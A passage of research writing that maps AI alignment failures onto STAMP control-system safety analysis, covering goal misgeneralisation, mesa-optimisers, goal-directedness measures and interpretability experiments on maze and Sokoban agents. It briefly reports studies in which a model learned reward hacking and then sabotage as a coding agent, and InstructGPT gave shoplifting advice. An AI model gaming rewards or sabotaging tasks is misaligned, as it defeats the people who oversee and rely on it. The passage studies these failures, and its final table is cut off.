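AI safety research makes a distinction that looks much like the *Handbook*'s. Building on earlier work, Shah and colleagues distinguish between the designers' wishes, the blueprint they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. Reward misspecification is a gap between the wishes and the blueprint, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a network keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Researchers often call the first gap outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

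Reward misspecification seems to correspond to a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralisation to a flawed implementation. Fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) or a change in operating conditions would then correspond to an algorithm that becomes inadequate over time.

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is an experiment with small game-playing networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the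 coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dealt with the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The system had been trained with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the critic and the part of the system that chose actions had departed from the reward function in different ways.

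The agents did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see coins would miss the coin, given that it would sometimes run into it by accident. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels went for it much more reliably.

On the proposed mapping, this was a flawed implementation, because the reward function was right and the policy did not follow it in the test levels. But when a programmer implements a specification badly, someone could usually have found the error by checking the code against the specification. The CoinRun agents reached the coin reliably in the levels they trained on. Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward there, so no check confined to those levels could have shown which of the two the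 agents had learned. The remedy also differed from an ordinary bug fix, because Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels and left the reward function alone. This suggests that the flaw was in the training distribution, which is part of the designers' blueprint if the blueprint is defined broadly.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, makes this clear in its definition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent with true reward *R* undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it behaves like a maximiser of some other reward *R*′ in both the training and test environments, but a maximiser of *R* would behave that way only in training.

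Langosco and colleagues also suggest a practical way to distinguish the two failures. Unwanted behaviour scores highly on the reward function used in training if the reward was misspecified, but poorly if the network's goal has misgeneralised. An investigator who still has the brake network's reward function could apply it to the recorded overrun, and a high score would suggest that the reward was misspecified.

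The test is harder to apply when rewards come from human judgements. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned using people's preferences between answers, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that training had mostly used harmless questions, so giving informative answers was consistent with the feedback. But OpenAI had also told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had been inconsistent on such questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

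### When reward does not state an objective

Calling a misgeneralised policy a flawed implementation assumes that the reward function describes what the network was supposed to implement. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward doesn't usually play this role. Suppose a robot receives a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish in the centre of the view and grasping it. This process need not give the robot a concept of reward, let alone a desire for it. Turner thinks the proper role of reward is not "to encode an objective, but a reinforcement schedule".

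Turner argues that selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who mainly try to maximise it. The CoinRun agents fit this account well, because moving right had always accompanied the coin.

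Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the environment. Some other algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximises reward, but Turner objects that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. This objection has less force for brake control in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, although the algorithm would then converge on the best policy for the simulated aircraft. People also disagree about how many algorithms the essay covers. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, posted in response to the essay, reports the view of the writer known as Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If a system consults a reward function while planning its actions, that function is plainly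 part of its control algorithm.

Whether a network wants reward matters little for the mapping, since engineers judge a program against its requirements document even though the program doesn't want to satisfy it. Turner's claim that reward need not express what the designers want matters more. Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps to help learning. For example, they might give a brake network extra points early in training whenever it touches the brakes, but a deployed network that braked constantly to maximise those points would be useless. In that case, the reward function is a tool for producing the policy and would be a bad standard for judging it. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the designers meant the reward function to describe good behaviour before calling a departure from it a flawed implementation.

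Turner has also criticised the division into outer and inner alignment itself. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he objects to the strategy of writing a loss function that captures what people want very accurately, training the AI with it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The mapping is open to some of the same criticism, because it treats a network as correct only if it optimises the reward function everywhere, even though a brake network that stopped safely for some other reason would be acceptable.

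An experiment on a large language model makes the border between specification and implementation even harder to draw. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating could earn reward. It learned to cheat, which is reward hacking and fits under flawed specification. But it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, which the reward function did not specify. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The wrong reward on one kind of task had thus changed behaviour on others, and changing the prompt prevented this without changing the reward.

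### Inadequacy over time

A control algorithm can become inadequate without changing. Leveson and Thomas's phrase "changes or degradation" covers worn equipment and altered software, but a network's weights don't wear out, and if nobody retrains the network, only its surroundings can change. This makes the third kind of flaw hard to separate from goal misgeneralisation, which by definition appears when a network operates in conditions that differ from those in its training.

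In one experiment, Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a grid, where it earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters, but then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

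The shield-collecting agent could be classed either as flawed from the start or as having become inadequate over time. It did well until the monsters were gone, but its policy was the same at step 200 as at step 1, so the flaw was always there, and the agent itself brought about the conditions that exposed it. One way to decide is to check which conditions the designers said the system should handle. An airliner's brakes have to work on wet runways from the day it enters service, so a network that controls the brakes and fails on wet runways was flawed from the start. A scheduling assistant built in 2019, and not specified to handle a pandemic, became inadequate when one began.

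When learning continues during operation, the policy does change. Shah and colleagues let another agent learn without interruption in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. As its skill improved, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The algorithm became inadequate because its skill had improved, a change that an engineer checking for "degradation" would be unlikely to look for. An analyst reviewing updates to a deployed network therefore needs to consider gains in ability as well as losses.

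### Incompetence and wrong aims

The label "inadequate control algorithm" also doesn't show whether the controller was good at what it was doing. Suppose one brake network overruns a wet runway because it pumps the brakes erratically, while another brakes smoothly and precisely but overruns because its training favoured comfort. If both registered the runway correctly, the argument by elimination leads to the same label for both.

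Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, usually by following an expert that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its reward. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison in a presentation of the CoinRun work, where changing the contrast of the agent's view makes the agent incompetent.

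In an STPA study, the upside-down view and the changed contrast would probably count as inadequate feedback, because the agent no longer received the images it had learned to use. So not every case of incompetence is a fault of the control algorithm. The erratic brake network is a clearer example of such a fault, because its readings and its picture of the runway are correct.

The difference affects how bad the outcome can be. In the spheres experiment, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero. An incompetent controller can still cause a fatal accident, as the erratic brake network shows, but its errors don't systematically push the process in one direction. A capable controller with a wrong aim can keep steering the process towards the same bad result.

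It also affects which repairs will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. A better transition model would probably make the policy more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions may only help the policy plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. In STAMP terms, the transition model belongs to the process model, so an engineer who responds to an accident by improving the controller's process model of the aircraft could make another accident more likely.

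To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Let τ be a recorded path through the environment. They calculate its probability under a mixture of agents, each of which pursues some reward function *R*, and under a mixture of devices, which are fixed rules *d* for reacting to what is immediately in view:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *p*(*R*), summed over reward functions

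*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *p*(*d*), summed over devices

If the policy earns little reward in the new environment, but its paths are on average more probable under the agent mixture, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, with paths constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The probability that an agent produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route.

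Since Langosco and colleagues designed these paths for the purpose, the result shows only that the measure works in simple cases. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the possible objectives, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so it would not be feasible for an airliner's brake system.

Shah and colleagues' criterion is easier to apply. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the network was capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally call a network capable of a task if a little further training or a change of prompt soon makes it perform well. An engineer could train the brake network that favours comfort on a few simulated wet landings that show the right braking. If it learned to stop in time with much less training than an untrained network would need, it probably already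 had most of the necessary ability. The criterion also requires that the network's original behaviour fit some other goal, such as a smooth ride. Nothing inside the network has to represent that goal, so the engineer could make this diagnosis without knowing whether or where the network encodes comfort.

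## Three meanings of a goal and where each sits in the controller

The word "goal" has several ordinary uses, and they give different answers to whether a goal is part of the control algorithm. An engineer who says the brake network favours a smooth ride may only be summarising its behaviour. Someone who says a thermostat's goal is 20 degrees usually means that the device holds the number 20 and acts on it. An airline that calls stopping before the end of the runway its crews' goal may mean only that it has told them to do so.

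- A controller has an assigned goal when its designers, its instructions or a higher-level controller have given it an outcome to bring about or maintain.
- A controller has a represented goal when some internal state encodes an outcome, and altering that state redirects the controller's behaviour towards another outcome.
- A controller has an attributed goal when the assumption that it pursues some outcome predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside it encodes that outcome.

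The table below applies these definitions to four controllers. The first is a thermostat with an adjustable set point. The second is a lookup table that copies the thermostat by listing "on" or "off" for each tenth of a degree. The third is a chess engine that looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent makes the best replies. The fourth is a language model that receives its task in a prompt.

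| Controller | Assigned goal | Represented goal | Attributed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 degrees | 20 degrees, from the householder | The set point | Keeping the room at 20 degrees |
| Lookup table | 20 degrees, from whoever wrote the table | None | Keeping the room at 20 degrees |
| Chess engine | Winning, from its programmers | A high score on the evaluation function | Winning, in most games |
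| Language model with a prompt | The task in the prompt | The prompt, if it counts as part of the controller | The task, or following instructions in general |

### Goals that come from outside

An assigned goal can appear in several places in STAMP. In her 2004 paper, Leveson quotes the systems theorist Ralph Miles, who wrote that over every technical system lies a social system that "provides purpose, goals, and decision criteria". Her 2011 book traces such a goal down the control structure of Ontario's public water system, where the goal is to keep the public from being exposed to contaminants such as *E. coli*. For the whole system, this goal becomes the safety constraint that water quality must not be compromised. For the local utilities, it becomes a responsibility to add enough chlorine and measure how much remains in the water. If a manager then ordered a utility to raise its chlorine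 dose, the goal would reach the utility as a control input.

A higher level can prescribe actions in detail, or it can set objectives and let the lower level choose how to meet them. Leveson warns that managing by objectives requires an explicit statement of the values to apply and an effective way to communicate them to the lower level. Her warning applies to a trained network because a reward function or a short prompt leaves it much freedom in how it meets an objective.

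An assigned goal or instruction can itself be defective. In 1994, American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots had orders to switch to an older radio mode for aircraft types that couldn't receive their jam-resistant broadcasts, but the list of these types that came with the orders omitted the Black Hawks. Leveson classes this as an unsafe input. The pilots could have followed the orders exactly and still failed to reach the helicopters by radio.

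An analyst finds a controller's assigned goal by reading requirements, procedures and prompts. These documents show what the controller is supposed to do, but the assigned goal may have no effect on the controller. An assigned goal therefore can't by itself be the "wrong aim" of a misaligned network, unless the people who assigned it made the mistake. Otherwise, the assigned goal is the standard that the network's aim fails to match, and that aim must be a goal in one of the other two senses.

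### Goals stored in the controller

In the earlier notation, a control algorithm selects the action *A*(*m*, *c*) from the process model *m* and other inputs *c*. If the controller has a represented goal *g*, one can write the same rule as *B*(*m*, *c*, *g*), where *B* is the rest of the selection process. To test for *g*, an engineer replaces it with another goal and leaves *m* alone, because changing a belief in *m* can also redirect behaviour. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. If the engineer overwrites its stored room temperature with 25, the heater switches off, but the next sensor reading corrects the record and the room returns to 20. If the engineer changes the set point to 16 instead, the room settles at 16.

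The lookup table shows why the definition needs one more condition. An engineer could make the table keep the room at 16 degrees by changing the 40 entries for 16.0 to 19.9 degrees from "on" to "off". But the engineer would have to work out every new action in advance, whereas with the thermostat the engineer supplies only the new outcome, and the rest of the device, unchanged, determines the actions. If rewriting the actions counted as altering a goal, every system would have a represented goal, since anyone can redirect a system by replacing its whole policy. The boundary is a matter of degree. A table that stored a single adjustable threshold between "on" and "off" would have a set point again.

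STAMP does not settle where a represented goal belongs in the controller, as Leveson's varying treatment of the thermostat's set point showed. She considered treating people's value systems as inputs but said this "oversimplifies their role and origin", and she thought it was too early to classify such influences.

A goal that a network acquired in training seems to belong in the control algorithm, as a part that the standard diagram doesn't draw separately. It helps determine which action the network selects when its beliefs are held constant. It isn't a belief about the process, and nobody supplies it while the network operates. The householder's 20-degree setting, by contrast, reaches the thermostat as a control input before the device stores it.

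Whether a language model's prompt counts as a represented goal depends on where the controller ends. If the controller is the whole agent, the prompt meets the definition, because a user can redirect the agent by rewriting the prompt, without working out the new actions. If the controller is the model alone, the prompt is an input. Only experiments on the model's internals can show whether its activations encode the task in a form that an engineer could find and change.

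### Mesa-optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a stricter standard for saying that a learned system has a goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. By the same standard, most image classifiers were produced by optimisation but don't optimise anything themselves.

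Training searches through possible weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and its criterion for choosing between outputs is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base optimiser's criterion, called the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that performed well. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

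For a mesa-optimiser, the earlier function *B* chooses the action *u* that maximises *g*(predicted result of *u*, given *m*). The predictions depend on the process model, while *g* and the search belong to the control algorithm. Calling a misaligned goal a flaw in part of the control algorithm makes most sense in this case.

The chess engine fits this form by design. Suppose its evaluation function counts only material, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search starts giving pieces away. The programmers wanted the engine to win, which the score only approximates. The engine may take a queen even if this allows a checkmate one move beyond the depth of its search.

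Even someone with the engine's complete source code may have to decide whether a number represents a goal or a belief. One could treat the material count as a prediction of who will win. An inflated value for bishops would then be a false belief and belong in the process model. This reading is quite plausible if the engine always prefers a checkmate, when it finds one, to any amount of material, since it then seems to use material as a substitute for winning wherever its search stops.

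Hubinger and colleagues' example of a misaligned mesa-optimiser goes wrong in the same way as the CoinRun agents. It is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and it may acquire the mesa-objective of reaching red things and still pursue it when the doors are blue. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as the problem of removing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In this strict sense, a network without a mesa-objective can't have an inner alignment problem, but its behaviour can still go wrong in much the same way. For example, an agent with a fixed tendency to turn towards red patches might also end up at the red objects.

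### Competence without search

A policy can be competent without any internal search. The lookup table controls the room as well as the thermostat does, and neither searches. A brake network could have learned a suitable response to each common combination of speed and runway condition. If training favoured gentle braking, the network would overrun a wet runway without comparing stopping points or storing any preference between them. The flaw would be in its responses, and an engineer would find no separate goal to correct.

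Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Search may not be necessary, since a thermostat has a represented goal, in the sense defined above, and only compares two numbers. It may not be sufficient either. Suppose a brake network searches for the valve setting that will produce a target hydraulic pressure, but fixed responses determine the target. The network meets the definition of an optimiser, and its objective is accurate pressure. But this objective doesn't explain why the aircraft overran, because the network produced the target pressure.

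A network can therefore have a represented goal without searching, and even if it does search, the search's objective may not govern the behaviour that matters. A mesa-objective is best treated as one kind of represented goal. The wider test for a represented goal is whether changing the stored outcome changes where the system ends up. This test is closer to what a safety analyst needs, because an engineer might make that change.

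### Goals inferred from behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. They observe that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one. A bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but we learn nothing by attributing that objective to it. An attributed goal must help an observer predict the system's behaviour better than they could without it.

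This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as saying that we are justified in ascribing such mental states when doing so helps to predict behaviour. On this view, the thermostat and the lookup table have the same goal.

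MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function *U* that assigns a value to each outcome. A system may pursue *U* well or badly, so they consider every level of expected utility it could achieve. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that achieves that expected utility, because this choice adds the fewest further assumptions. They then find which of these policies best predicts what the system does and compare its predictions with random guessing.

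When the system makes a single decision *d* in a situation *s*, the predicting policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]), summed over all available actions *d*′.

The parameter β represents how strongly the decision follows the utility function. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β rises it approaches the best policy. The measure for the system's actual policy π is

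MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available actions and E_π is an average over what the system does. For a sequence of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up the terms for each step, and the predicting policies also take later rewards into account.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction of its choices also gives a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random between two directions gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moved at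 random would score zero.

The same calculation works for a brake network that always brakes lightly, if half the landings are on wet runways and heavy braking is the only alternative. If the utility function rewards only a smooth ride, which light braking always provides, the network gets the maximum score of 0.69. If it rewards only stopping in time, which requires heavy braking on a wet runway but not on a dry one, the network scores 0.35. This is because the network always does the wrong thing on wet runways, and a policy with a very large negative β predicts this perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system that reliably minimises a utility function scores as highly as one that maximises it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

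A score of 0.69 for comfort doesn't show that anything in the network encodes comfort. The mistaken controller described earlier, which always records the runway as dry, brakes in the same way and would get the same scores. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor reads two degrees too high keeps the room at 18, just as an accurate thermostat set to 18 would. Someone watching the room would attribute the same goal to both thermostats, although the householder would want to change the set point on only one of them.

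An attributed goal has no location in the control diagram because it describes the whole policy, which combines the process model with the control algorithm, and because it depends on the environment in which the controller acts. It could be a caption for the entire loop, but it isn't part of the control algorithm.

### Which outcomes and which environments

Whether an observer attributes a goal to a system depends on which outcomes the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the class of utility functions is wide enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The observer has to choose outcomes beyond the actions, such as whether a file ends up in the right folder.

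For a system that takes instructions, the variables must also include the instruction. Suppose an agent sorts invoices by date or by amount, and its prompt asks for each equally often. If the agent always obeys, a utility function that rewards sorting by date, whatever the prompt, predicts its choices no better than chance and scores zero. One that rewards sorting in the requested order scores 0.69, the maximum. If every prompt had asked for sorting by date, both functions would have scored 0.69. The observer would then need a wider range of situations to choose between them, as with the CoinRun agents, which could have been heading for the coin or the end of the level.

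A good attribution can also be narrower than the goal that training rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded region of a small grid world with a cliff from one square to four. The best policies became less goal-directed towards the reward function, because an easier task provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But these policies still headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and when the researchers searched over possible utility functions, they found narrower ones that predicted the behaviour better than the reward function did.

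MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires running various policies in the environment and may be infeasible for large systems. A low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables. They suggest that understanding the algorithm inside a network could overcome some of these problems, although in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

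### Many goals for one policy

MEG makes the strong assumption that one number, β, describes how well a system pursues its goal. Real controllers can fail in more systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about goals without assuming anything about how well the agent pursues them. They had people in mind, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

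They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and errors, including false beliefs. The observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, so further observation would add no information. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

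Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. Their proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The brake network could therefore have any goal, provided its planner pursues that goal poorly in a way that produces the network's actual behavior. The proof counts any function from rewards to policies as a planner, and most possible replies restrict which planners the observer may assume.

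One might hope that simplicity would exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then give three pairs that are compatible with any policy and that they consider degenerate:

- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything.
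- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The greedy planner's reward function is the bottle cap's objective again. Each of these pairs needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, since applying its planner to its reward function produces π. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs, at least in a programming language that can express these operations briefly.

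Simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy, so is a pair with reward −*R* and a planner that reverses the reward before doing what *p* would do. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program. So describing a network as skilfully pursuing comfort is about as simple as describing it as trying to avoid comfort but always choosing wrongly. MEG leaves the same ambiguity when it allows β to be negative.

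### Replies to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but these results don't show it. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of many biases, that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple method. Most of this evidence is specific to people, so it supports the conjecture less strongly for a brake network, though someone would still have to decide which of the network's actions count as errors.

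Another objection to the conjecture is that the sensible pair could be complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. For example, a list of a chess engine's move in every position would be astronomically long, so the shortest program that reproduces its moves probably contains a search and an evaluation function. A preference for simplicity might therefore lead an observer to the right machinery. But the observer still wouldn't know which part to call the goal, because the pair with zero reward could use the same program, with the evaluation function counted as part of the planner.

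Another objection is that the argument would also apply to physics. One could divide the history of the universe into initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing, or into empty initial conditions and laws that list every event. Yet physicists use simplicity to choose between theories with some success, which is a good reason not to dismiss simplicity altogether. But a division into planner and reward has to do more than reproduce known behaviour, because an engineer needs the right division to know whether correcting the brake network's belief about the runway would correct its braking.

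Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with zero reward remains among the simplest when running time also counts, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. They also argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people had suggested, wouldn't rule out degenerate pairs, because a pair could meet the requirement by combining two of them, one for some states and the other for the rest.

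They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about what other people want. MEG's single parameter β is one such assumption. For a trained network, we can draw others from the training record. If the network performed well on many simulated landings, we can reasonably assume it was competent in those conditions, which rules out the planner that pursues the opposite goal and always chooses wrongly. This assumption is weaker in conditions unlike those of training, which is usually where people ask what the network was pursuing.

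The theorem concerns an observer who sees only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the algorithm behind it may reveal more. In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms call, but an observer who can read the one Alice uses can tell whether she wants to win or lose.

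Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A line of code that compares "chance of winning" with one half reveals a goal only if that variable actually tracks the chance of winning. The variables in a trained network have no names, so an investigator has to find out what an internal state encodes before treating it as a goal.

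## Evidence of goals inside trained networks

To show that a network represents a goal, researchers must be able to read from its internal state which outcome it is heading for. They must also be able to alter that state so that the network heads for a different outcome and is still good at reaching it.

Neither reading a state inside a network nor altering it is enough on its own to show that the state represents a goal. A network may encode information that it never uses, so a successful reading proves little about behaviour. Altering the state also proves little if the network becomes incompetent, because almost any damage changes behaviour. For example, cutting a wire in a thermostat stops it from keeping the room at 20 degrees, but this does not show that the wire was the set point.

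### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in an image and outputs several grids, called channels, whose positions roughly match positions in the image.

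During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. If the network were choosing based on the length of the trip, only the number of steps should matter, since it can't move through walls. The result suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

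Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had high activations where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The network's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also steer the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, which often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each target square, so that long paths were not penalised. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network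 must have other ways of tracking it.

The cheese channels pass the first half of the test and partly pass the second, because the edited network still finds its way around walls but can't be sent to every location. However, these channels encode the location of the cheese. After an edit, the network behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else, much as a thermostat responds to a false temperature reading. In STAMP terms, the edit changes the process model. To change the final goal, an engineer would have to make the network head for something else while it still represented the cheese's location correctly.

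Mini and colleagues came closer to this by adding two vectors, which are lists of numbers, to the network's activations or subtracting them. They made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but they found that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. They made the second vector by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right point was higher up. Adding this one drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the network away. These vectors can shift the balance between cheese and corner, but they may do so by changing what the network detects in the maze.

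### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each, which keep a memory between moves, and it runs through all three layers three times before every move. The design has no built-in simulator or search procedure.

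To read the network's memory, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the activations at its own square, yet these probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the predictions improved, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

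They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. For each answer *k*, a probe has a vector *w*ₖ that it uses to recognise that answer. They added this vector to the activations *g* at a square, giving *g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ. They used the vector for "never" on squares along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route, so the success rate also depends on how well the network can solve the level that way. The table gives the success rates for edits in each layer, with vectors from untrained, random probes for comparison.

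| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
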